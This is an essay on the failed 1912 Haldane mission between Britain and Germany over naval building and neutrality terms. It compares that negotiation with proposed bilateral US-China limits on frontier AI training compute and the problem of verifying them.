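# The 1912 Haldane Mission and Bilateral Limits on Frontier AI Training

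## Background: the naval race and the idea of limiting AI training

The Haldane mission was a visit to Berlin in February 1912 by Richard Haldane, the British secretary of state for war, who hoped to find terms on which Germany would slow its building of battleships. The talks had failed by that spring, and the two countries were at war a little over two years later. The diplomatic record suggests that the talks failed mainly because Germany wanted a British promise of neutrality in a future war and the two governments could not agree on the wording, although the popular explanation is that Britain did not trust German figures. The cause of the failure matters today because some researchers propose that the United States and China agree to limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI). Better inspection might resolve doubts about each side's figures, but it would do little to settle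 a dispute over political terms.

### Dreadnoughts and the Navy Laws

Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in February 1906, fourteen months after approving the ship. It was larger and faster than earlier battleships, and carried ten heavy guns instead of a few heavy guns and many lighter ones. The yearbook Jane's Fighting Ships rated it equal to two or three of the older ships. Sondhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that Dreadnought made every previous design obsolete, so Britain's long lead in older ships no longer mattered and Germany had a chance to catch up.

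From then on, governments and newspapers measured naval strength by counting dreadnoughts, a practice Sondhaus likens to counting nuclear warheads in the Cold War. The count usually includes battle cruisers, which had similar guns but were faster and more lightly armoured. Naval writers call both kinds capital ships. The ships were easy to count because there were few of them, each took two years or more to build, and their size made them hard to hide.

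Germany announced its shipbuilding plans in advance through Navy Laws, statutes passed by the Reichstag (the German parliament) that fixed the size of the fleet and the number of new ships each year. The law of 1898 provided for nineteen battleships, three new ships a year and automatic replacement after twenty-five years. The law of 1900 doubled the number of battleships to thirty-eight. An amendment (Novelle) in 1906 added six large cruisers and allowed for heavier battleships. The Novelle of 1908 alarmed Britain most. It cut the replacement age to twenty years and raised the build rate to four capital ships a year from 1908 to 1911, to be followed by two a year until 1917. The sixteen ships in the first period and twelve in the second were the twenty-eight still outstanding from a planned fleet of fifty-eight.

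Under these laws, the Reichstag could not legally shrink the programme later by withholding money. The British Parliament, by contrast, voted ships one year at a time, and the number changed with party politics, from four capital ships in 1905-6 to three in each of the next two years and two in 1908-9. German ministers therefore could not know what Parliament would vote the following spring. British ministers could read Germany's programme to 1917 in a published statute, but the statute did not show when a shipyard actually started work, and suspicion on that point set off a naval panic in Britain in 1909.

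Britain followed the two-power standard, the rule that the Royal Navy should be at least as large as the next two navies combined. It had reason to want so large a navy because it depended on imported food. By 1900, about 58% of the calories the British ate came from overseas. In 1906 the German navy became the second largest in the world. While it remained among the top three, the rule required Britain to add a ship for every one Germany added.

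### Tirpitz's lever

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office from 1897, planned to build two German capital ships for every three British. Many naval strategists of the time believed that the smaller fleet had an even chance of winning at that ratio. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) describes the intended fleet as both a deterrent and a means of coercing Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power. Tirpitz reasoned that Britain could not destroy such a fleet without losing so many ships that France and Russia, its older rivals, would become a danger.

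The plan left little room for a negotiated limit. Tirpitz held that Germany must refuse to bargain until the programme was complete, because until then the fleet would be too weak to give it leverage. Sondhaus, citing the admiral's memoirs, writes that Tirpitz never intended to let the building rate drop to two ships a year in 1912. A further Novelle was to make up the difference. The German government was considering that Novelle when Haldane arrived in Berlin.

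By then one of the plan's assumptions no longer held, because Britain had settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904, in the Entente Cordiale, and with Russia in 1907. Neither agreement obliged Britain to fight, but France and Russia were allied with each other, and Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary and Italy. A British promise to stay out of a continental war would therefore have concerned France and Russia as well as Germany. In 1911 a Franco-German crisis over Morocco, in which Britain backed France, made such a war easier to imagine.

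The race strained both countries' finances. Sondhaus puts the German naval budget for 1908-9 at £17 million, up from £13.9 million the year before. The usual annual rise had been about £1 million. British naval estimates for 1908-9 were £35.2 million. Britain funded further building through new taxes in the "People's Budget" of 1909, which led to a constitutional crisis. Germany had more trouble finding the money because it also paid for the largest army in Europe, its national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, and the Reichstag resisted new taxes. Bönker concludes that the race was decided almost as soon as it started, though in number of ships Tirpitz came closer to his goal than that suggests. Britain entered the First World War with forty-five dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany with twenty-six, four short of the thirty that Tirpitz's ratio required.

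Six men dominated the dealings of 1912. Haldane, a lawyer who had studied in Germany and spoke the language, belonged to the wing of the governing Liberal party that favoured a strong navy. So did Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, who protected the understandings with France and Russia. Winston Churchill had argued for fewer ships in 1908 but changed sides after becoming the minister responsible for the navy in October 1911. In Berlin, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chancellor from 1909, wanted better relations with Britain and less strain on the budget. Tirpitz wanted the ships and, in Bönker's account, had the power to veto any deal. The emperor, Wilhelm II, ranked above both and had told a senior British diplomat in 1908 that he would not limit the programme.

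### What training is, and why some people want to limit it

An AI model acquires its abilities through training. A developer feeds text, images or practice problems to a network of billions of adjustable numbers, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Developers train such models on AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations in parallel. They install thousands of these chips in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and the fast connections that let many chips work on one task.

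Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. A chip that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 10^22 FLOP in about 116 days.

Laboratories use their chips for more than training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause by two rival powers, divides a leading laboratory's compute among serving customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer, all of which use the same hardware. Unlike a dreadnought, which had one purpose, a data centre of a given size may be doing any of these things.

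Advocates of limits on AI training start from the fact that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. They particularly fear superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which might escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, attributes recent advances first of all to the growing computational resources that developers put into training. Its commentary argues that restricting both those resources and research on better algorithms would greatly reduce the near-term danger. The draft states its limits in computing operations because they are relatively easy to define and measure.

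Proposed limits on AI training vary in strictness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers restrictions on new training runs that range from a mild slowing to a full stop. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap on the compute that a developer may use to train an AI, and expects models to keep improving under the cap through better data and algorithms. Other proposals would give regulation to an international agency, or concentrate advanced research in an international monopoly like the one that American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that these schemes face some of the obstacles that have long hampered proposals for atomic control.

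Most such plans centre on the United States and China because they lead. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest state. A country that stops alone gives its rival time to catch up, but on Gan's analysis, if both stop together, neither loses ground to the other as long as each can respond in time to the other's secret work. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a long scenario called Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary of the plan, the two governments reach agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Semafor that the group was "not exactly de-growthers". It wants the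 benefits of AI and thinks that getting them depends on avoiding the risks.

*AI Race*, by Prasad and Welch, argues that pausing is itself dangerous because even a brief Chinese lead could tempt Beijing into a gamble over Taiwan. This is a stronger argument against a one-sided pause than against a matched one. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, objects even to matched limits. It contends that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American law would hold American companies to the terms. The strength of this objection depends on how well inspectors could detect cheating, because a verified treaty would not need to rely on trust in Beijing's intentions.

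By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had announced no limits on training it. After a summit in Washington in September, they promised a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent also insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead. The same week, the US Commerce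 Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### How the two cases compare

In 1912 Britain and Germany could count each other's capital ships. Each worried about how fast the other could build more, and each would have had to check for itself that the other was keeping to any limit. AI chips and data centres are the nearest modern equivalent of the ships. Growth in a country's computing capacity corresponds to the rate of shipbuilding, and a ceiling on training compute corresponds to a limit on ship construction.

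Prasad and Welch write that by 1908 Germany had four dreadnoughts to Britain's two. Those numbers match what each country ordered that year, but a reader who took them as totals would think that Britain had already lost its lead. Sondhaus counts nine British dreadnoughts built or building to Germany's four when the Admiralty drew up that year's programme. On his count Britain was still ahead, though its lead was about to shrink because Germany was ordering more ships.

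In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre argue that a limit's prospects depend partly on whether its terms are clear, whether states can verify one another's compliance, and how few states have to join. A deal between two powers has an advantage on the last point, but verification poses a problem common to most arms control. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who describe a transparency-security trade-off in which access good enough to prove that a country is complying may also expose weaknesses that its rival can exploit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that the parties distrust each other, so it includes chip tracking and checks on how the chips are used.

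The comparison between the naval race and AI is far from exact. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a class of warship. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, but accept that the competition could include a race in military uses. In the United States, private companies build most AI systems. AI also has no equivalent of the Navy Law, a statute from which foreigners could learn years ahead how much a rival meant to build.

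No published work appears to apply the Haldane mission to AI in detail. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) mentions the dreadnought in one sentence, as a classic case of technology affecting international relations. Prasad and Welch use the naval race to illustrate a contest without a finishing line but do not discuss the talks. Bellin (2023), in *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, applies the history to American and Chinese fleets. Finke surveys earlier treaties for lessons about AI and includes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but not the failed negotiation ten years earlier. The comparison therefore has to combine work by historians of Anglo-German relations with separate research on computing and verification.

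According to an essay on the LSE blogs, much of the naval history used to compare Chinese-American rivalry with Anglo-German rivalry comes from books Arthur Marder published in 1940 and 1961. Bönker reports that many historians of the Royal Navy now play down the German threat as the driver of British policy, while specialists on the German fleet still take the challenge seriously.

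## What happened in the talks of 1912

### Ballin, Cassel and the British memorandum

Two businessmen opened the talks. Albert Ballin, who ran the Hamburg-America shipping line, was a friend of Wilhelm II. Sir Ernest Cassel, a German-born financier in London, knew the emperor well and had known Churchill since Churchill was a young man. Ballin wanted Churchill and Tirpitz to meet, because he had learned from long experience of business disputes that men who had never met seldom reached agreement. In a draft letter to Cassel of 7 January 1912, now in the Churchill Archives Centre, Churchill questioned whether it would be useful for him to join King George V on a visit to Germany, and regretted what the German naval build-up had done to relations. Two days later Cassel warned Ballin that everyone in London regarded the growth of the German navy as a grave menace.

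Churchill and David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, then decided to approach Berlin. Churchill's motive was partly domestic, since he expected to get money for ships more easily if he could tell Parliament that Britain had tried and failed to ease the rivalry. With the agreement of Grey and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, they gave Cassel a short memorandum to take to the emperor. Haldane (1920), in *Before the War*, traces his mission to an informal message from the emperor, who wanted the two cabinets to exchange views directly. But he adds in a note that the message was a reply to the memorandum, so the first written proposal came from London.

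The memorandum had three points. In the first, headed "Fundamental", Britain asked Germany to recognise that naval superiority was essential to Britain, not to increase the existing German naval programme and spending, and to slow and reduce them if possible. In the second, Britain undertook not to obstruct German colonial expansion and offered to discuss whatever Germany wanted. In the third, it welcomed proposals for mutual assurances that neither power would join in aggressive designs or combinations against the other. Such an assurance fell well short of neutrality, because a country could honour it and still enter a war it believed the other had started.

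Cassel delivered the memorandum in Berlin on Monday 29 January. He found the emperor delighted, Bethmann Hollweg earnest and cordial, and neither of them sure which colonies Germany wanted. He returned the next day with a friendly letter from the emperor and a summary by Bethmann of the new Novelle, which the German public had not yet seen.

Churchill and his colleagues read the summary through the night. On 31 January he sent Grey his conclusions in a letter, a copy of which is in the Churchill Archives Centre. Under the existing law Germany would start two capital ships a year for the next six years, and he had planned to answer with four and three in alternate years. He now expected Germany to start three and two in alternate years, which he would meet with five and four. Over the six years Germany would start fifteen ships instead of twelve, and Britain twenty-seven instead of twenty-one,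 or two extra British ships for each extra German one. He put the additional cost to Britain at no less than £3 million a year. The only compromise he could see was for Germany to keep its programme the same size but spread the six years of building over twelve, which would allow Britain to slow down too.

Cassel put this idea to Ballin in a telegram on 3 February. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, he drafted it with Churchill, Haldane and Grey. They warned that negotiations would be difficult or impossible if the new programme forced Britain to spend more. If Germany changed the "tempo" enough to make a serious British increase unnecessary, a British minister would go to Berlin, privately at first.

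Ballin's secretary carried the German reply to London on 5 February. The German government would discuss both countries' naval plans, and expected to be able to meet British wishes if it received sufficient guarantees that British policy would be friendly to German interests. Ballin was blunter in a covering letter, which Bethmann had advised him not to send. He wrote that the bill already asked for only half of what the first draft had, and that a further cut would look like a surrender to London. Germany would also expect changes in the British programme and a "clearly defined neutrality agreement". He asked that the British delegate bring a naval expert, but Haldane chose to go without one, saying that he did not understand all the technical details but knew enough for the discussion.

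### Haldane in Berlin, 8 to 10 February

The emperor opened the Reichstag on 7 February and announced bills to enlarge the army and the navy. Haldane arrived in Berlin the next day. Sir Edward Goschen, the British ambassador, had gone to London on 4 February to prepare the visit and was back in time to meet him, according to the editorial commentary on Goschen's diary in *1912* (2009). Haldane called the trip private, but German papers were already printing rumours about it, according to a cable from Berlin in the Taranaki Daily News' *Lord Haldane in Berlin* (1912). One rumour was that he had come to discuss armaments with the emperor, and another was that he would hand over Walfisch Bay, a British enclave in German South-West Africa.

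Haldane met Bethmann at the British embassy on 8 February. By his own account, based on notes he made after each interview, Haldane assured the chancellor that Britain had no secret military treaties, but warned him not to count on British neutrality if Germany attacked France and tried to occupy its territory. He also said Britain would lay down two keels for each ship Germany added. Bethmann took this calmly, remarked that his admirals and generals were "pretty difficult", and proposed a neutrality formula. Haldane came away thinking him an honest man in a weak position.

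The next day, after lunch at the palace, Haldane spent nearly three hours with the emperor and Tirpitz, discussing only ships. Tirpitz defended the new programme and wanted an understanding that would cover British building too. He complained that the two-power standard was hard on Germany. Haldane answered that both countries were free to build and that Britain must remain so. He asked Germany to restrain itself but offered no fixed limit on British building, though he argued that it would follow whatever Germany did. He also told the emperor that the world would laugh at an agreement on friendship if Germany began it by ordering more ships.

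The three men could not agree on a ratio between the fleets, so they decided to leave shipbuilding out of the text of any agreement and deal with it in a separate German announcement. Accounts differ on what that announcement would contain. At six that evening the emperor wrote to Ballin that the agreement would be purely political. Once the two governments had published it, he wrote, Tirpitz would tell the Reichstag's committee that Germany still wanted the third active squadron, but would not begin the first of the three extra battleships until 1913 and would ask for the other two in 1916 and 1919. "Haldane agreed to this and expressed his satisfaction," the emperor added. He told Ballin that he had made endless concessions and could go no further.

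Haldane remembered Germany conceding more and himself promising less. In his version, the emperor would announce that a general agreement had entirely changed his wishes about the new law, that the law would be delayed, and that Germany would at least spread its future building over a longer period. He recalled promising only to report to his colleagues and leave the question of ships to them.

The emperor's note is the better evidence of what the Germans believed that evening, because he wrote it within hours and Haldane published his narrative eight years later. But the note does not prove that Haldane had the authority to accept anything. Asquith (1923), in *The Genesis of the War*, describes him as an explorer who was not even a negotiator in the full sense. Asquith also maintains that German sources confirm Haldane's account on all material points. That is fair for the conversations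 with Bethmann, but not for the meeting with the emperor, who thought he had closed a bargain. Even so, the one practical suggestion Asquith remembered Haldane bringing home was a delay in starting the three ships, which is close to what the emperor had written down.

Haldane dined with Bethmann that night and afterwards briefed the French ambassador, Jules Cambon, to assure France that Britain was seeking a relaxation of tension and not a new alliance. On Saturday 10 February he saw the chancellor for the last time and pressed him again about the ships. Bethmann privately seemed to agree, but said that the forces against him were almost too strong to overcome. He also said that Germany could not treat slower shipbuilding separately from a political formula. He now proposed a formula that would have bound each country to "benevolent neutrality" if the other became entangled in a war. Haldane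 gave him no hope that Britain would accept it, and the two men redrafted it as a promise to make no unprovoked attack. Bethmann did not say whether the new version would be enough for him. They made more progress on Africa and the Baghdad railway, a German-backed line that Britain feared would give a rival a route to the Persian Gulf.

The mood was hopeful when Haldane left. On 11 February the emperor sent him a bronze bust of himself, according to the Stratford Evening Post's *Lord Haldane's Visit* (1912). Haldane was optimistic in his report to the Cabinet but listed three worries. He expected Germany to insist on the new law, he had heard that Tirpitz might replace Bethmann as chancellor, and he had found nobody in firm control of German foreign policy.

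### The "luxury" speech

On 9 February, the day Haldane met the emperor and Tirpitz in Berlin, Churchill gave a speech in Glasgow that offended much of Germany. Some accounts wrongly place the speech in Parliament in March, and others in the weeks after Haldane had gone home. Churchill had read the emperor's Reichstag speech in the evening papers while waiting for his train to Ireland. He spoke in Belfast on the 8th, then crossed to Glasgow intending to reply to it.

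Contemporary newspapers rule out the later dates. According to the press cable *Britain and Germany*, Berlin papers were still arguing over Churchill's speech and Haldane's visit on 12 February. A writer in the *Neueste Nachrichten* thanked Churchill for his candour while his colleague was in Germany "with his claws in velvet gloves". Asquith also places the speech at Glasgow in February. The emperor probably contributed to the confusion. In a telegram of 19 March, he complained about a speech Churchill had just made in the House of Commons, then asked what apology Germany had received for the remark about luxury.

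Churchill argued that Britain would perish without naval supremacy, whereas Germany had been a great power before it had a single ship. He therefore called the British navy a necessity and the German navy "more in the nature of a luxury". The word "luxury" sounded worse in German, and *Luxusflotte* (luxury fleet) became an angry catchphrase.

Churchill's colleagues reproached him when he returned to London. To general surprise, Haldane told the Cabinet that the speech had helped him. Churchill later recalled Haldane saying that he had read parts of it aloud to the emperor and Tirpitz. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the speech and the meeting took place on the same day, and Haldane does not mention doing so in his own account of the meeting. But Haldane had made much the same case to Bethmann the day before.

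The phrase can hardly have decided the fate of the German naval bill, the Novelle, although Asquith thought it helped German nationalists to pass the bill. The emperor had announced the bill two days before the speech, and Churchill had predicted on 31 January that the Reichstag would pass it without resistance, even from the Socialists.

### What the Novelle contained

At the meeting on 9 February, the emperor handed Haldane a confidential copy of the draft law and allowed him to show it to his colleagues. Haldane saw that it was long and complicated, put it in his pocket without reading it, and gave it to the Admiralty in London. Churchill reported on it to the Cabinet on 14 February.

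The three extra battleships were a small part of the plan. Germany's main aim was to keep more of its existing fleet ready to fight. Every autumn the navy discharged almost a third of the battle fleet's crews and replaced them with recruits, most of whom came from inland. This left the fleet considerably less ready for war for a long period. Many other ships sat in reserve with skeleton crews. The Novelle created a third active squadron of eight battleships, mostly by taking ships out of reserve and manning them fully. In its final form, it changed the fleet as follows.

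| | Under the earlier laws | Under the Novelle |
|---|---:|---:|
| Battleships, all | 38 | 41 |
| Large cruisers, all | 20 | 20 |
| Small cruisers, all | 38 | 40 |
| Battleships in the active fleet | 17 | 25 |
| Large cruisers in the active fleet | 4 | 8 |
| Small cruisers in the active fleet | 12 | 18 |
| Battleships in commission, including part of the reserve | 26 | 29 |

The first three rows show the fleet growing by three battleships and two small cruisers. The Admiralty focused on the active fleet, where the number of capital ships ready at once would rise from twenty-one to thirty-three. Churchill had counted on the British fleet being able to rest in winter, when recruits filled the German ships, but the new squadron would end that. On 9 March he told his colleagues that Germany would have twenty-five battleships, perhaps twenty-nine, fully manned in every season. Britain then had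 twenty-two in home waters, even counting its Atlantic Fleet.

The German government presented the same law as a milder change. In a memorandum attached to the bill, it pointed out that half the reserve battleships were already in commission under the old rules. Since the Novelle reduced that share to a quarter, the total in commission would rise only from twenty-six to twenty-nine. The two governments also counted torpedo-boat crews differently. Churchill told the Cabinet that Germany would permanently man all or nearly all of its torpedo boats, instead of half. Germany's memorandum presented the same clause as a saving, because the old law had provided seventy-two full crews and seventy-two partial ones, equal to 116 full crews, and the navy now wanted only ninety-nine. Both counts were correct, but Britain was counting boats that could sail at short notice, while Germany was counting men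 against an allowance it had not fully used.

The number of men surprised the British most. Churchill reported that the new law would add 15,000 officers and men, for a total of 101,500 in 1920. Grey later told Count Metternich, the German ambassador in London, that the British had expected an increase of 4,000 to 5,000. The German government disputed the Admiralty's figures, but the categories in its own published schedule add up to about 15,150. The experts also came close on submarines. The draft gave no total, so they estimated fifty to sixty new boats from the 121 extra officers it set aside for submarines. The published plan was for six a year until the navy had seventy-two, of which fifty-four would have crews.

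The Admiralty overstated the change in one respect. Churchill told the Cabinet to prepare to face twelve battle cruisers in the active fleet, but the law as passed put eight there and four in reserve.

Haldane later wrote that the British had "no notion" of the increases in small craft, submarines and personnel before they read the draft. That is only partly true. Churchill had known about the third squadron since the end of January and had already planned to recruit more sailors in response, but London had not known the scale of the increases. Cassel admitted in March that he had described only the battleships in his own statement for the British government and had perhaps passed too quickly over the rest.

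Germany gave Britain the text of its naval law before publishing it, and the Admiralty accepted the text as a true statement of German intentions, so distrust of German figures does not explain what happened next. The disclosure harmed the talks more than vagueness would have. While British ministers were thinking about three battleships, a delay in starting them could seem a real concession. Once ministers had read the whole draft, they saw that Germany could delay all three and still carry out most of the increase that worried them.

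### The end of the talks

Grey told Metternich that he was very pleased with the mission, and Asquith and Bethmann both spoke hopefully to their parliaments. Berlin then heard nothing for several weeks. When Grey next raised the matter with Metternich, he objected to the larger crews and asked about torpedo boats and submarines. Metternich replied that the Cabinet evidently did not accept what Haldane had arranged. Grey answered courteously, but the Germans took his answer as confirmation that Metternich was right.

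To Berlin this looked like a broken bargain, because German officials believed that Haldane had settled the building dates with them and had agreed to leave the third squadron and its crews out of the negotiations. But Haldane told the Cabinet on his return that he had warned Bethmann on 8 February that a third German squadron would oblige Britain to keep five or even six in home waters. Cassel, who met Ballin's secretary at Marseilles on 9 and 10 March, hinted that Haldane had gone too far in Berlin on a subject he did not know well enough. Cassel also thought that Britain would settle for later building dates if they satisfied Churchill.

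The Wairarapa Age's *Germany and Britain* (1912) carried a cable in early March reporting hints in Berlin newspapers that the government was modifying its programme because of Haldane's visit. But Bethmann privately wrote to Ballin on 8 March that the bill's provisions must stay as they were, and that Britain had no right to interfere with the number of sailors Germany put on its own ships. He described the emperor's decision to fix 1913 and 1916 for two of the extra battleships as a far-reaching concession, though he would have preferred to leave the dates open.

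Bethmann was also struggling to hold his position at home. When the emperor learned that Britain might bring battleships from the Mediterranean to the North Sea, he said he would treat the move as a cause for war and mobilise. Bethmann offered his resignation, and the emperor backed down. Asquith thought Bethmann made a fatal mistake by not insisting on resigning, because he stayed in office with less authority while Tirpitz gained more.

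On 12 March Metternich indicated that Germany might give up the Novelle in exchange for a suitable political formula. This is hard to reconcile with Bethmann's letter of four days earlier, and Churchill understood that Germany would at most modify the law. On 14 March the Cabinet discussed a draft in which Britain promised to make no unprovoked attack on Germany and to join no combination formed for that purpose. Haldane and Lewis Harcourt, the colonial secretary, wanted the draft to include the word "neutrality", but Grey refused. Metternich asked Britain to add a sentence promising neutrality if others forced a war on Germany.

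Ballin, meanwhile, had gone to London and talked with Churchill for several hours. Churchill still hoped that a political agreement would bring concessions on the ships, and was willing to let experts from both countries check the disputed crew figures. When Ballin returned to Berlin on 16 March, the emperor and Bethmann told him that the bill would go forward unchanged.

Bethmann rejected the British draft on 18 March. The emperor telegraphed Ballin the next day that Britain had broken the agreement and that any new talks would need a different basis. Bethmann, less angry but more pessimistic, wrote to Ballin the same day that the problem was in itself too difficult to solve.

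The German government published the naval and army bills a few days later. Cassel suggested returning to the neutrality question once the excitement had passed, and Grey and Metternich kept exchanging drafts for about two months, largely because neither government wanted to be blamed for stopping. Asquith told Grey that he doubted they should continue. He thought Germany would accept nothing less than a promise of neutrality, which Britain could not give, and that Germany was offering nothing firm in return. Metternich had warned Berlin that further naval expansion would lead to war, and Asquith believed this had greatly displeased the emperor. Metternich resigned that spring, officially because of his health.

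The Reichstag passed the Novelle by a large majority, and the emperor signed it on 14 June. The law kept part of what he had offered Haldane. Germany would start one extra battleship in 1913 and another in 1916, with no year set for the third, so it planned fourteen capital ships between 1912 and 1917 instead of the fifteen Churchill had expected in January. The law still provided for the third squadron and its crews. Haldane left the War Office the same month to become lord chancellor, and took no further direct part in negotiations with Germany.

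## Ships for neutrality: why no terms satisfied both governments

Bethmann had told Haldane that he could not slow shipbuilding without a political formula, so the naval talks came to depend on the wording of a few lines. The two governments drafted at least five versions in February and March 1912. All of them read like promises of good behaviour, but they differed in what Britain would have had to do if Germany and France went to war.

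### The drafts compared

Bethmann's opening draft, as Haldane recorded it on 10 February, applied no matter who was to blame for a war. If either country was at war, the other would observe at least "benevolent neutrality", which meant staying out of the fighting while favouring its partner in other ways, and would try to keep the war from spreading. The duty of neutrality did not apply where it conflicted with existing agreements, and neither country could make new agreements that would stop it from remaining neutral.

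A revised German text, which Asquith prints in full, had six articles. It ruled out unprovoked attacks and limited the duty of neutrality to wars in which the partner "cannot be said to be the aggressor". If "obvious provocation" by a third country forced Britain or Germany to fight, the two would only exchange views. The text kept the provisions on existing and new agreements.

The date of this revision shows how soon Bethmann gave ground. Asquith says Bethmann sketched the text in his earliest conversations with Haldane. In July 1915, according to that month's press cable *Britain and Germany*, a semi-official Berlin newspaper dated it later, after a British counter-proposal. Asquith is probably closer on the date, but the text was not all Bethmann's work. Its article on unprovoked attacks matches almost word for word the language that he and Haldane worked out together on 10 February.

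Grey's formula of 14 March promised that Britain would make no unprovoked attack on Germany and follow no aggressive policy towards it. It added that Britain belonged to no treaty or combination with such an aim and would join none. Grey later tightened the main promise, so that Britain would "neither make nor join in" an unprovoked attack, and Germany was to promise the same. Metternich wanted another sentence saying that Britain would stay neutral if others forced a war on Germany.

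| | If Germany attacked France | If France attacked Germany | If each blamed the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethmann's opening draft | Britain stays out and favours Germany | Britain stays out and favours Germany | Britain stays out and favours Germany |
| Revised German draft | Britain may help France | Britain stays out and favours Germany | Britain may help France only if it can call Germany the aggressor |
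| Grey's formula | Britain may help France | Britain may not join the attack | Britain makes up its own mind |
| Grey's formula with Metternich's sentence | Britain may help France, unless something forced Germany to attack | Britain stays neutral | Germany claims British neutrality as a right |

By the middle of March the two sides were close to agreement on cases where the aggressor was clear. Grey told Metternich that Britain might not be able to sit still if Germany set out to crush France, but that it would give France no support in attacking Germany. They had not settled what would happen in a war where each side blamed the other, which the alliances made the most likely kind. The British Foreign Office later described how such a war might start. Austria would attack Russia, Germany would support Austria, and France would have to help Russia because Russia was now fighting two powers.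 Germany would then be at war with France without having obviously started the war.

No draft named a judge to decide which country was the aggressor. In a statement of August 1915, summarised in the New Zealand newspaper report *Diplomacy of 1912*, the Foreign Office argued that Germany would always say others had forced it into war, and pointed to the war then under way. The statement was wartime propaganda, but the defect in Metternich's sentence was real. In a disputed case, Britain would have had to stand aside or be accused of breaking its word.

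The provisions on other agreements were lopsided too, although their wording was the same for both countries. The exemption for existing agreements would have left Germany free to fight beside its allies, Austria-Hungary and Italy. It would not have covered Britain's understandings with France and Russia, which fell short of alliances. The ban on new agreements would have stopped Britain from turning either understanding into an alliance. The Foreign Office called the terms "grossly unfair and one-sided", and Asquith repeats that judgment.

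### Why non-aggression was cheap

Britain could promise not to attack Germany because it had no wish to do so. The promise left it free to fight beside France, which ministers thought they might one day need to do. The reason, as Haldane had explained to Bethmann, was that Germany would hold ports a few hours from the English coast if it took Dunkirk, Calais and Boulogne. Asquith maintains that this alone would have forced Britain to refuse the neutrality formula, even if it had never come to terms with France.

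A promise of neutrality would also have had effects long before any war. Once France and Russia learned that Britain would stand aside, either might have made its own terms with Berlin. Grey disliked even the word "neutrality" and told Metternich that it would suggest Britain had promised more than the text contained.

Berlin saw little value in the British offer, which required little of Britain. According to *Britain and Germany*, the German government thought such assurances "already existed in the relations between civilised States". Bönker notes that Germans did fear a sudden British strike, but a formula would hardly stop a government prepared to launch one. Bethmann needed to know what Britain would do if Germany was already fighting France and Russia, and Grey's text left that open.

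Grey would not commit Britain to France either. In November 1912 he wrote to Paul Cambon, the French ambassador in London, that consultations between the two countries' military experts committed neither government to fight, but that if either expected an unprovoked attack, they would discuss whether to act together. T. G. Otte, a biographer of Grey, regards the refusal to Germany as consistent with Grey's wider policy of keeping both sides unsure what Britain would do. This uncertainty gave Germany a reason to hesitate before attacking France, and France a reason not to provoke Germany.

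### Ships now, a promise for later

Even if the two governments had agreed on the wording, they would have been exchanging very different things. Germany would have given up or delayed ships that it could build later, since the Reichstag had enlarged the programme in 1906 and 1908 and could do so again. Britain would have made a promise that nobody could test until a war began, and Germany would then have had no remedy if Britain broke it.

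When Grey mentioned that German policy might change, Berlin replied that British policy might change too, after Germany had given up the security that its naval law provided. Neither government had an answer to the other's point. A treaty could state what the present ministers intended, but they might not stay in office. Haldane had come home worried that Tirpitz might soon replace Bethmann, and Grey could lose office at a general election.

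Britain risked more than Germany, however. If the bargain collapsed after two years, Germany would have lost two years of extra building and could start again, but Britain might find that France and Russia had already made other arrangements. Britain would also have found it hard to promise neutrality in instalments, matching each ship Germany left unbuilt, because the announcement itself would have damaged its relations with France and Russia.

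Britain was also unsure how many ships it would get in return. Metternich told Grey that Bethmann could recommend giving up the essential parts of the Novelle only in return for a far-reaching and unambiguous guarantee of neutrality. He also said there was no chance of Germany withdrawing the bill, though it might modify it. Haldane had brought back a delay in building three battleships, which left most of the increase untouched.

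Churchill estimated that having no agreement would cost Britain at least £3 million a year, which gives a rough idea of what a deal was worth. That was less than a tenth of the annual naval budget, and Britain could have saved most of it only if Germany had dropped the entire increase. A delay in three ships would have saved less, and ministers had to weigh that saving against the possible loss of France and Russia.

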